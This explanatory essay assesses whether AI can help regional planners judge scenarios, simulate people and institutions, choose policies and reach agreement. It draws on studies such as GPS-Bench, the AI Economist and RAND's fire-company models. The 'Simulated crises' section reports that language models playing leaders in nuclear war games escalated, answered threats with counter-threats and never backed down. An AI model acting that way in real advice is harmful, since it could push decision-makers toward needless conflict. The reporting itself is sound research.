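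A story cannot be more probable than any single event in it. Suppose a scenario begins with half of a region's clerical jobs disappearing by 2030, which has a 20% chance of happening. A bank then closes its call centre (60% likely if the jobs disappear), its staff strike (40% likely if it closes) and the government taxes automation in response (25% likely if they strike). The probability of the whole story is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 1.2%.

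Readers often think a scenario is more likely when it includes more events, because each event seems to explain the next. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In one of their experiments, some professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although its scenario required both events to happen.

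Language models could make this error more common because they can add convincing detail to every scenario in a set. No one seems to have tested this. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, the AI wrote risks as chains of events, including one in which the assisted-dying app leads to mass public health crises, widespread loss of life and international outrage. On average, experts rated the risks above the middle of the likelihood scale for all four products, even the app, which does not exist. Nobody rated shorter versions of the same risks, so the effect of the detail is unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing one group only the first event in a chain and another group the whole chain.

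Detailed scenarios can also move people to act. UNSW Business School describes a manufacturer that used AI to turn bland supply-chain scenarios into a vivid account of a year-long blockade. Its executives then invested in local suppliers. The investment may have been wise, but the story's vividness was not evidence that a blockade was coming.

Abdelwahed and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. In the Australian method, managers score each scenario from one to five for probability, urgency and two kinds of disruption. If they do this just after reading a page of lively prose, the detail is likely to raise their scores. It would be safer to reduce each scenario to a one-sentence outcome and have people estimate its probability before they read the story. For the region, that outcome would be "half of the clerical jobs disappear by 2030".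 The 20% chance of that is high enough to justify planning for it, whether or not a strike and a tax follow.

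## Can AI simulate how people and institutions would respond to a policy?

A scenario in which half of the region's clerical jobs disappear doesn't show how employers, unions and clerks would react to the region's plan. Planners have wanted computer simulations of such reactions since the 1950s. Language models have revived interest in this because they can play a clerk or a minister without anyone writing rules for how they behave. In tests so far, simulated people have reproduced many survey answers but exaggerated the effects of changes. Simulated institutions have been less accurate than a single model reasoning about all of them at once.

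### World models and city models

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for a private group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model, World3, to calculate how population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources affect one another. In the model's main run, world population reached six billion in 2000, peaked at seven billion in 2030 and then fell as death rates rose. That peak was too low, since the real population passed eight billion in 2022. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the model's inputs to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still produced growth followed by collapse in the coming decade, though the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

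A good fit so far is weak evidence for the collapse, because a world about to decline and one about to level off can look alike while both are growing. World3 also does not represent individual companies or governments. Its equations link world totals, and they treat all non-renewable resources, from oil to phosphate rock, as a single quantity. Donella Meadows, who helped build it, trusted its general conclusions more than its numbers, some of which she called pure guesses.

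Douglass Lee's *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973) attacked a different kind of model, which American planners had built to predict land use and traffic in cities. Lee concluded that these models had achieved none of their goals. He thought that for each purpose there was either a cheaper way to learn more or a more useful question to ask. The models needed enormous amounts of data, were hard to understand, and were expensive. San Francisco spent $500,000 on one, then effectively abandoned it because it cost so much to use.

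*Models in planning* (Batty, 2001) adds that the models treated cities as always close to equilibrium, and that their biggest practical fault was a poor fit with what policymakers wanted to know. They could estimate a suburb's growth but gave little information about who would lose from it.

Language models fix some of these problems. The old models usually treated a whole census district as one unit, whereas a language model can represent a single clerk who has a mortgage and no car. Users can also describe almost any policy in plain words. Lee's complaint about data still applies, because the most accurate simulated people so far required long interviews with real ones. His complaint about complexity applies even more, because nobody can trace an answer through billions of parameters. Computing is also an obstacle again, although Batty thought in 2001 that it had almost ceased to be one.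 *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that simulations with language models need vastly more computing than conventional ones, which discourages researchers from repeating them.

### How a simulation with language models works

Researchers have simulated individuals since the early 1970s with agent-based models, in which many simple actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. The economist Thomas Schelling used one to show how separate neighbourhoods can form even when people only want some neighbours like themselves. Social scientists objected that people do not live by a handful of "if-then" rules.

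A language model can replace the rules. The researcher gives each actor a description, such as "a 52-year-old clerk with two children", and perhaps evidence about how similar people have behaved. The program then describes a situation and asks the model what the actor does. The program stores the answer in the actor's memory, passes any messages to other actors, updates the situation and repeats. At the end it adds up what everyone did. *Generative Agents* (2023) drew attention to this method with a simulated town whose inhabitants remembered events, made plans and spread news.

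Suppose the region wants to tax employers that replace clerks with software, and to spend the revenue on retraining. In the first round, a simulated employer might announce that it will move work abroad. A simulated union reads the announcement and threatens to strike, and simulated clerks decide whether to enrol at a college. After several rounds, the program counts the jobs and the students.

If 420 of 1,000 simulated clerks enrol, the result is 42%, with a margin of error from random variation of about three points. Simulating 100,000 clerks would shrink that margin to 0.3 points. But the same language model simulates every clerk, so adding more clerks won't average out an error it makes about clerks in general. *S²-MAS* (2026) provides 500 million personas for simulating whole societies, and its household profiles have 36 fields based on survey data, but a bias in the underlying model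 could still affect every persona.

Researchers have used simulated people to study a universal basic income and campaigns against vaccine hesitancy. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses them to study how adults with different skills might judge Canada's national AI strategy, and *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) uses them to study attitudes to retirement. Planners need to know how closely the simulated people in such studies resemble the people they represent.

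### A thousand simulated Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments, then repeated the main measures two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model information about one person at a time and asked it to answer as that person would.

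According to *Conditional Endorsement*, the simulated people in the original version reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. That version became known for this figure. The researchers have since revised the paper using Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and the revision lets readers compare such figures with simple baselines.

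| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Age, race, political views and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A score of 85% is less impressive when a method that ignores individual differences scores 75%. Basic facts about a person gave the model almost no advantage over that method, although many simulations use nothing else. The interviews helped, and shorter ones might have been enough. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the model still matched 67.1% of the answers.

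The region could therefore build a fairly good panel of simulated clerks, but it would have to interview real clerks first. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, so payments alone would cost $60,000 for 1,000 clerks. An older statistical method without a language model matched 72.6% of the answers, about as well as simulations based on the interviews and surveys combined. But it had to learn from other people's answers to the same question, and planners have none for a policy that nobody has proposed before.

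Policies are meant to change what people do as well as what they think, and the simulated people were much less accurate at predicting actions than opinions. In games in which participants divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger, the model given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 that would have come from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 from one session to the next. The simulated players also made choices closer to the ones that earn the most money than real players did. A simulation might therefore predict that a clerk will accept any retraining offer that pays, even if she would turn it down because she hated school.

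The five experiments come closest to testing a policy, because each compared people who experienced some change with people who did not. Simulations based only on demographic facts overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Using interviews and surveys reduced this to 4.9. If that factor applied to the region's vouchers, a simulated gain of ten points would mean a real gain of about two. But the factor is a median from five experiments and could be quite different for vouchers, so planners can't just divide by five. The language models used to predict cause and effect in a strategy game had a similar weakness, because they predicted the direction of effects better than their size.

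The simulations were better at ranking the experiments by effect size. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92. A planner might therefore use simulated clerks to choose which three of ten leaflets to test on real clerks. But there were only five experiments, and with so few, a single large effect can produce much of a correlation like this.

Simulated people are also too similar to one another. When they were based only on demographic facts, the spread of their answers was typically 70% of the real spread, and with interviews and surveys it was 87%. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that check for this problem find it. The missing variation affects the extremes most. Suppose that clerks' anger about a plan follows a bell curve, and that those more than two standard deviations above the average would strike. Of 60,000 clerks, about 1,370 would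 strike. A simulation with 70% of the real spread would show only about 130, and planners might dismiss the risk of a strike.

### GPS-Bench

A policy's results also depend on institutions, which leave public records. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used such records to test whether language models can predict how institutions respond to real policies.

Their collection contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other government measures about AI, mostly in English and many from the United States. For 679 policy cases, people used cited evidence to record which actors a measure affected, what those actors did and whether they gained or lost. The researchers sort the actors into 34 roles, such as regulators, start-ups and courts. They describe each actor by its dated history of votes, lobbying, company filings or trade, instead of inventing a personality for it. A separate language model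 labelled another 4,235 records, which the researchers used for training but kept out of their main tests.

The benchmark has three tasks: predicting whether a measure will be adopted, identifying the actors it will affect, and saying whether each of them will gain or lose. Any training uses measures from before 2024, and the tests use measures from 2024 onwards.

The researchers compare several ways of using a language model. In joint reasoning, one model reads about the measure and all the actors and answers for everyone. With separate actors, the model answers for one actor at a time without seeing the others. They can then let the actors read one another's positions and revise their answers once, or exchange messages over several rounds.

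| Task | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Will it be adopted? | Jurisdiction only, no language model | 0.86 |
| | Model with the measure | 0.80 |
| | Model with the measure and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Who will be affected? | Joint reasoning | 0.39 |
| | Separate actors | 0.28 |
| | Separate actors after one revision | 0.27 |
| Who gains and who loses? | Joint reasoning | 0.77 |
| | Separate actors | 0.65 |
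| | Separate actors after one revision | 0.64 |
| | Separate actors after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

Adoption predictions are scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted measures and the share of failed measures that a method predicted correctly. Always predicting failure would score 0.5. Predicting from jurisdiction alone would have scored higher than a model given the content of the measure, because legislatures differ so much in how often they adopt measures. In the data that the researchers used to check outcomes, the US Congress enacted only 14 of 558 bills related to AI. When the model was also given earlier events, such as a scandal or a previous bill, it beat the jurisdiction baseline by only 0.03.

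The other two tasks use versions of the F1 score, the metric that evaluators used for tools that sort public comments. On average, a policy measure affected about five of the 34 roles. A method that always marked all 34 as affected would score roughly 0.26, and the separate actors scored only slightly higher, at 0.28. Simulated actors answered yes far too often when each was asked in isolation whether a measure concerned it. A model that sees the whole list can compare the actors and pick those with the most at stake.

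Joint reasoning probably has the same advantage in predicting gains and losses, because one actor's loss is often another's gain. A model that looks at one actor at a time may miss that a rule restricting online platforms can benefit consumers, regulators and the courts. Messages recovered some of the lost accuracy over three rounds, but this benefit was fragile. In runs of up to 20 rounds with two other models, one measure of accuracy improved for about five rounds and then levelled off, while the F1 score did not improve consistently.

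This is a reason for the region to start by asking one model who would gain and lose from a tax on automation. A simulation that models employers, unions and colleges separately would be worth the extra cost only if it gave a better answer.

These scores do not show what current models can do, because the benchmark's main tests use a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ends in September 2021. That cutoff keeps the outcome of a measure from 2024 out of the training data. A newer model might reason much better, but it might also have been trained on the outcome. The comparisons between methods are more informative than the scores themselves, although they too could change with better models.

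Another weakness of the adoption scores is that leaked outcomes are hard to exclude. A measure counts as failed only once its legislature has adjourned, which can take two years, so Le and colleagues found only three failures recent enough to rule out a leak. Getting one of the three wrong would lower balanced accuracy by 17 points, so they left this strict test out of their main results. They have instead recorded predictions for 68 pending measures and plan to score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

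### Records, personalities and messages

Simulation builders often add detail to make actors more lifelike. In GPS-Bench, detailed descriptions of actors' interests raised the score for gains and losses from 0.64 to 0.70 with GPT-3.5, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.45 with a DeepSeek model. Examples of actors' past behavior helped more consistently. Further training on the records raised a small open model's score for gains and losses from 0.60 to 0.72, though on a different set of test cases from the one in the table.

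The region's planners would therefore do better to collect evidence of what local employers did when they last bought software or lost a contract than to invent colourful personalities for them. This evidence will have gaps, because the public record covers lobbying and lawsuits better than private negotiation, and an employer's most important reaction may be a decision it never announces.

Messages between simulated actors look like politics but may change very little. In one example, ten actors argued for ten rounds about the 2022 American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. They sent 270 messages, none of which changed another actor's position. Le and colleagues think the actors' material interests kept them from changing their positions. The models might also simply have followed the descriptions they were given. In a larger set of tests, actors sent 77% of their messages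 to others who already agreed with them.

When the researchers let 13 actors propose joint projects on the same issue, none of the 77 coalitions they formed included both an American and a Chinese member. The researchers then added one instruction, that each actor include a rival, and 37 of 72 coalitions included both. An analyst who wants evidence that a compromise is possible could get it by adding a similar instruction, so a planner should read the instructions before the results.

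Le and colleagues argue that simulating actors separately remains useful because it reveals who might lobby or join forces with whom. However, the benchmark does not score most of this detail, and one of their own examples shows that it can be wrong. Simulated versions of the chip company NVIDIA and of Microsoft independently proposed to cooperate on an American research programme. Both companies did contribute, but the record shows six firms making parallel commitments to a government programme, with no deal between NVIDIA and Microsoft.

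### Simulated crises

Military planners have long used war games, in which people play the leaders of rival states. Language models can now play every part and repeat the game many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) studied whether models would make conflicts worse if they made the leaders' decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) examined how to control the models' tendency to escalate.

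*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. When each side's threats were credible to the other, the conflict sped up. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did occur, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating. Under pressure, a model sometimes reduced the violence, but none withdrew or met the other side's demands.

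Real leaders have sometimes backed down, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. A simulation in which leaders never back down leaves out some of the outcomes a planner would most like to understand. It may exaggerate the danger of a crisis, and it could lead a government to rule out making an offer that a real opponent would accept.

The paper also finds that the models' behaviour supports several well-known theories of deterrence and misperception. This is ambiguous evidence for the theories, because the models were almost certainly trained on text about them. A simulated leader may follow the strategist Herman Kahn's account of escalation because crises work that way, or because the training text includes Kahn's work and many discussions of it.

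No one can check the results against real nuclear wars. The games are better evidence of how language models behave when someone asks them for strategic advice, and for that purpose the models don't need to resemble people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) takes this approach, testing how leading models tend to act in scenarios that include escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

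### Checking a simulation against reality

Validating a model means checking whether it matches reality closely enough for its intended use. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language models simulated people interacting with one another. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour seemed plausible. Seven others had some firmer evidence but used it only to support such judgements.

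The judges were sometimes the researchers, sometimes paid volunteers and sometimes another language model. *Generative Agents* asked 100 people to compare the believability of answers from different versions of its characters. This test suits a computer game but is a poor one for policy, because language models are very good at producing text that sounds like a person. A simulated employer can sound convincing while reacting to a tax in a way no real employer would.

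Even when researchers compare a simulation with real data, they often measure the wrong thing. Studies of simulated social media have checked whether the posts resemble real ones in style, when the goal was to predict how people would react to a change in the site's algorithm. In one simulation, an early "like" on a comment led other simulated users to approve of it too, but the effect was stronger than it is among real people.

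A simulation can also reproduce a real pattern for the wrong reason. Schelling's model produced segregated neighbourhoods from residents' preferences alone, but critics pointed out that discrimination by banks and governments helped to segregate American cities. Suppose few clerks enrolled in the region's last retraining scheme because the buses stopped running before the evening classes ended. A simulation might match the low enrolment because its simulated clerks found the courses dull. It would then wrongly predict that running buses later would make no difference. A system that used this simulation to search for the best policy would make the same mistake.

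Most of the 35 studies drew their conclusions from a single run, even though language models can answer the same question differently each time. None carried out an adequate sensitivity analysis, in which researchers change the assumptions one by one to see which affect the result. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, Le and colleagues found that identical runs disagreed on a fifth of the predictions in their smallest test. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for researchers to check how stable their results are before publishing conclusions.

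The review covers work up to March 2025, and some later studies are more rigorous. GPS-Bench compares predictions with events, and the revised paper by Park and colleagues measures eight distortions. But *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, published in October 2026, still describes validation methods as being at an early stage. It mentions a two-step procedure in which a simulation must reproduce the results of known experiments before it makes new predictions.

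The region could run a similar test with its voucher trial. Before the results arrive, planners would use the simulation to predict what share of clerks will find new work with and without vouchers. They would run it many times with different wordings, and compare its prediction with a direct estimate from a single model and with a forecast of no effect. If it predicted a gain of 20 percentage points and the trial found four, they would know not to trust its estimates for other schemes.

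Even a correct prediction would not show what happens when 20,000 people retrain at once, and a simulation in which clerks and employers interact could add most here. Planners could limit the risk with a hybrid model, in which a language model decides whether a clerk applies for a job and ordinary code keeps count of the vacancies. If 20,000 simulated clerks finish their courses and the region has 3,000 openings, the code caps hiring at 3,000.

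## Can AI choose the best policy?

Planners who have a simulation of their region can use a computer to search it for the policy with the best result. This is called optimisation, and it needs a goal expressed as a number, a model that predicts that number for each policy, and a way of searching through the policies. AI has become very good at the search. Whether the chosen policy works in the real world depends mostly on the goal and the model.

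For the invented region's tax on automation, the goal could be the number of clerks employed in 2030, and the model could be a simulation of employers and clerks. The search could try every whole-number tax rate from 0% to 50% in just 51 runs. But ten policies with 51 settings each have more than 100 million billion combinations, so a search program has to use the results of its early attempts to choose which combinations to try next.

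### Simulated taxpayers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, applied this approach to income tax. Higher taxes let a government redistribute more money, but they also give people less reason to work. Economists often balance the two with a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez:

marginal tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

*G* is the value society places on extra money for people who earn above a given income, and *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as incomes rise. The elasticity, *e*, measures how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. If *G* is 0.2, *a* is 2 and *e* is 0.25, the best tax rate is 62%. If *e* is 1 instead, the best rate is 29%.

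The AI Economist drops the formula's assumption that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In its simulation, four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn money. A planner sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten years and shares out the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually favours those that score well. Workers score higher for having more money and lower for working more. The planner's score measures social welfare.

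This learning is unstable because each change in taxes alters the workers' best behaviour, which alters the best taxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the workers to random taxes before letting the planner start learning.

In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner's taxes were almost the same as the formula's. In the economy with trade, the planner did better than the formula under both definitions of welfare that the researchers tried.

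| Planner's goal | Gain over the Saez formula, 4 workers | Gain, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' wellbeing, with more weight on low earners | 8% | 2% |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The researchers gave the formula a fair test by trying many elasticities and keeping the one that produced the best result. But the formula did not account for the workers' effects on one another. When the planner raised a tax that only the best builder paid, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less.

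However, these economies are tiny, and with ten workers most of the gain on the first goal disappeared. The resulting taxes would also be hard to defend in a parliament. In the four-worker economy, middle incomes faced the highest rates, while the brackets just below and above them faced the lowest. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain such schedules intuitively and that their results are not ready for use in real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also does not endorse its AI policies for real policymaking.

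*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the learning programs with a small language model, which plays both the planner and up to 100 workers. The workers' skills and descriptions come from American census data. One worker might be a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and the planner adjusts the tax rates after seeing the results of earlier rates.

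According to the paper's abstract, the planner improved on the Saez formula, but in the detailed results the formula did better. With seven tax brackets, the planner raised welfare by 93% compared with current American tax rates, while a tuned version of the formula raised it by 114%. The tuning started from the planner's solution, so the comparison mainly shows that the planner had not found the best taxes. The 93% gain also depends on an invented penalty that cuts the welfare of workers who dislike their taxes.

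In another version, the workers elected the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. A planner that maximises total welfare can also leave some people worse off unless its goal gives them enough weight.

### Asking a language model to choose

A language model can also recommend a policy without an explicit goal or a simulation. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on homelessness, using 170 scenarios in which a charity has to choose between four policies. Forty scenarios were set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau, and ten had no particular setting. Two experts on each city except Macau ranked the options for ten local scenarios, and the researchers compared the experts' first choices with those of GPT-4.1.

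| City | GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts | The experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

Random choices would agree with the experts 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 did better than chance, and it agreed with the experts at least as often as they agreed with each other. But each city had only ten scenarios, so one different choice changes the experts' agreement by ten percentage points. The experts' disagreements suggest that many of the scenarios have no single best answer, so a high score would not prove that the model chooses well. GPT-4.1 also wrote nearly all the scenarios and options, so the test leaves out policies that only a local expert would have thought of.

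When GPT-4.1 and the experts disagreed, the model tended to choose policies that protect people from immediate physical danger, while the experts more often chose ones that build skills or social ties. For people living in their vehicles in South Bend, the model recommended a guarded car park, and the expert preferred grants to turn buildings into housing. A planner could reasonably choose either, but a city that followed the model every time would tend to put immediate safety first without having debated that priority. Asking a second model might not help, since most pairs of models made the same first choice in 70–80% of scenarios.

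Le Coz and colleagues also simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert disagreed. GPT-4.1's choices met the simulated homeless people's needs slightly better. However, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had translated each policy into changes in those people's behaviour, so the result depends partly on the effects DeepSeek-R1 assigned to each policy.

Planners can make the goal more visible by scoring policies separately from choosing among them. In *Large Language Models as Data Sources* (2025), GPT-4 scored climate policies on several measures of quality of life, and a standard formula turned the scores into a ranking that roughly agreed with one produced by informed people. A planner who disputes such a ranking can at least find the score that caused it.

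*Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports discussions with local policymakers about a system for homeless services in Los Angeles. The system has an explicit goal, which is to help as many people as possible leave homelessness within limits on resources and unfairness. It estimates how different kinds of help would affect each person, then assigns help to meet that goal. *Street-Level AI* (2025) instead asked ordinary language models to rank homeless people for aid. Their rankings were inconsistent and had almost no correlation, or even a negative one, with official scores. Official scores can be wrong too, but a person who is refused housing can challenge a published rule more easily than a ranking that changes from one run to the next.

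### Why the best policy in a model can fail

One reason is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its usual form, it holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Suppose the region pays its colleges for every trainee who finds work. At first, a college with 1,000 places takes anyone who applies. Of its trainees, 400 find work, but 250 of them would have done so without the course, so the course has helped 150 people. To earn more, the college starts to admit only the clerks with the best qualifications. It is now paid for 800 trainees, twice as many as before, but 750 of them would have found work anyway, so the course has helped only 50.

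An optimiser that counts only trainees in work would recommend the second admissions policy. A better search would make this worse, because it would find more ways to raise the count without achieving what the planners wanted. The region could instead count the jobs that the course adds, but it would need a comparison group to estimate them.

The other reason is that people may change their behaviour when the rules change, so a model built on how they behaved under the old rules can mislead planners about a new policy. The American economist Robert Lucas published this argument, known as the Lucas critique, in 1976.

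Suppose that 100 employers a year warn the region of possible cuts to clerical jobs, and 80 of them go on to make the cuts. Planners might conclude that a grant for employers who give a warning and then keep their staff would mostly save jobs that would otherwise be cut. But the grant would also give employers a reason to warn of cuts they don't plan to make. If 300 employers then give warnings and still only 80 had planned cuts, the region could pay 220 employers that would have kept their staff anyway.

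Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist avoids this critique because its workers adapt to every new tax. High earners learned to avoid tax by earning more in some years and less in others, which moved income into brackets with lower rates, and the planner still beat the formula. The workers' ability to adapt is an advantage over a model with fixed behaviour.

It is only a partial escape, because the workers can choose only from the actions that the programmers gave them. They cannot move abroad, hire an accountant or work for cash. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the absence of responses outside the model and on the chosen definition of welfare. Using language models does not by itself remove this limit. The workers in the LLM Economist can respond to a tax only by changing their hours or, in some versions,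 their vote. Simulated people may also react differently from real ones. If the region's simulated employers can only keep or dismiss clerks, the tax that performs best in the simulation may drive real employers out of the region.

### New York's fire companies

A dispute over much older models shows what can happen when a city acts on a convenient measure. In 1968 New York hired RAND to help improve public services, including the fire department. Fire alarms had almost doubled in five years, from 116,000 to 227,000, while the number of firefighters had barely changed.

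RAND's researchers built a simulation of the fire service because experiments with real fire engines would have been expensive or dangerous. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using "internal" measures of performance as proxies for "global" ones, such as deaths and damage. The main internal measure was response time, which was easier to predict than the global measures.

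The researchers also found that the average distance to a fire is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of available fire companies, the crews that each operate one vehicle. Suppose two districts are the same size, but one has 16 available companies and an average distance of half a mile, while the other has four companies and an average of one mile. Closing one company increases the distance by about 3% in the first district and 15% in the second. A planner who looks only at response time will therefore close companies where they are closest together. In New York, many of those places were crowded, poor districts that had many companies because they had many fires.

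In November 1972 New York City disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others. These changes and a policy of sending fewer companies to less serious alarms saved over $5 million a year, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*. More closures followed during the city's budget crisis.

In *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an excerpt from their 1998 book, the epidemiologists Wallace and Wallace (2017) blame the RAND models for much of the destruction that followed. They argue that the cuts fell mostly on poor Black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods and set off an epidemic of fires and abandoned buildings. They object that the models counted only the time a company took to reach the alarm box, although getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and longer in a crowded tenement. They also say that RAND timed 2,000 journeys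 by only 15 vehicles, most of them in Lower Manhattan and none of them a fire engine carrying hoses, and that averages over large areas hid the streets with the most fires.

*Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) gives the modellers' side; Kolesar worked on the project. Green and Kolesar write that the mayor's office demanded the later closures to save money and the fire department used the models to find those that would do the least harm. By 1978 the city had closed 24 fire company locations and permanently disbanded ten of the companies. Green and Kolesar accept that politics also influenced the choices. The researchers had proposed matching the number of crews to the evening peak in fires, but the firefighters' union blocked the proposal.

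It is hard to argue that the models alone caused the fires, because alarms were rising quickly before the first fire companies closed, and buildings burned in other American cities too. The historian Bench Ansfield argues that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance money (Temple University, 2025). Slower or smaller responses could still have let more fires spread, and a fire set by a landlord also does more damage if the nearest company has closed.

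The criticism of response time as a measure is stronger than the claim about the cause. According to Wallace and Wallace, a RAND researcher asked in the early 1970s what a minute of response time was worth, and proposed comparing distances with recorded damage. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) did this for 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970, but it appeared after the main closures. The city had therefore chosen which fire companies to close without a published estimate of how much damage longer journeys would do. Green and Kolesar say the analysis behind the closures also helped the city defeat lawsuits from the union and the affected neighbourhoods.

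### Looking for policies that work in many futures

Planners can look for a policy that does tolerably well in many possible futures, instead of the best policy for one predicted future. RAND researchers developed a method for this called robust decision making. It suits deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the goals. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for wicked problems such as climate change.

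Planners list their options and what they are unsure about, such as how fast employers will automate and how many other jobs will be available. A computer then calculates how each option would perform under many combinations of these conditions. Analysts look for the conditions in which an option does badly, revise it to cope with them, and test it again. According to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), planners use this method for water supplies, energy and coastal protection.

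A small example with two possible futures shows how this differs from ordinary optimisation. Suppose the region can choose between a small and a large retraining scheme. The costs below are invented, are given in millions, and include both spending and the harm from unemployment. An option's regret in a given future is how much more it costs than the best option in that future.

| Option | Cost if job losses are slow | Cost if they are fast | Average cost at a 20% chance of fast losses | Worst regret |
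|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scheme | 10 | 100 | 28 | 50 |
| Large scheme | 40 | 50 | 42 | 30 |

The small scheme is cheaper on average, but if losses are fast, it costs 50 more than the large one. The large scheme costs at most 30 more than the best choice in any case. A planner who trusts the 20% forecast would choose the small scheme, but one who doesn't might choose the large one.

If p is the probability of fast losses, the average cost is 10 + 90p for the small scheme and 40 + 10p for the large one. These are equal when p is 37.5%, so planners only need to know whether p is above or below that. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 30%, the small scheme is cheaper on average either way. If they say 20% and 50%, the choice depends on which of them is right.

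Choosing the scheme with the smallest worst regret ignores how likely each future is. If fast losses had only a 1% chance, the large scheme would still have the smaller worst regret, although its average cost would be about 40, compared with 11 for the small scheme. The result also depends on which futures the planners include. Suppose they add one in which clerical jobs increase and the large scheme costs 60 more than the small one because the region has to close new colleges. The small scheme would then have the smaller worst regret, 50 compared with 60 for the large scheme.

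The most useful result of such an exercise may be a new option. For example, the region could start small and expand the scheme at the first signs of fast losses. If this cost 20 under slow losses and 70 under fast ones, its average cost at a 20% chance of fast losses would be 30, only two more than the small scheme's. Its worst regret in the original two futures would be 20, the lowest of the three options. An AI system could search for many more such options.

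The new option works only if the early signs are reliable. If the region expanded the scheme whenever employers warned of job cuts, employers who wanted free training for their staff would have a reason to give false warnings. Claims for unemployment benefit would be harder to manipulate, but would come only after some of the clerks had lost their jobs.

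## Can AI help people agree on what to do?

Planners may know which policy would work and still fail to carry it out, because the people who would have to pay for it want different things or wait for someone else to pay. Suppose five towns in the invented region could share a training college. Each million a town contributes produces benefits worth two million, spread equally across the five. If every town contributes a million, each ends up a million better off. But a town gets back only 400,000 from its own million, so it is 600,000 better off not contributing, whatever the others do.

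The towns also have to agree on what the college is for. Clerks may want courses that lead to other office work, while employers want technicians. Some AI tools are designed to draft statements that people with different aims can accept.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the best-known of these tools, the Habermas Machine. They built it at Google DeepMind and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It is now a piece of history, since it ran on a language model several generations older than today's, but researchers still argue about its design and results. A group of about five people used it as follows:

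1. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the program picked a winner by simulating an election. The voting rule kept near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The program produced four winning statements in this way.
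4. The members ranked the four statements and privately criticised the one that came first.
5. The program used the criticisms to produce revised statements. The members ranked these too, then chose between the best original and the best revision.

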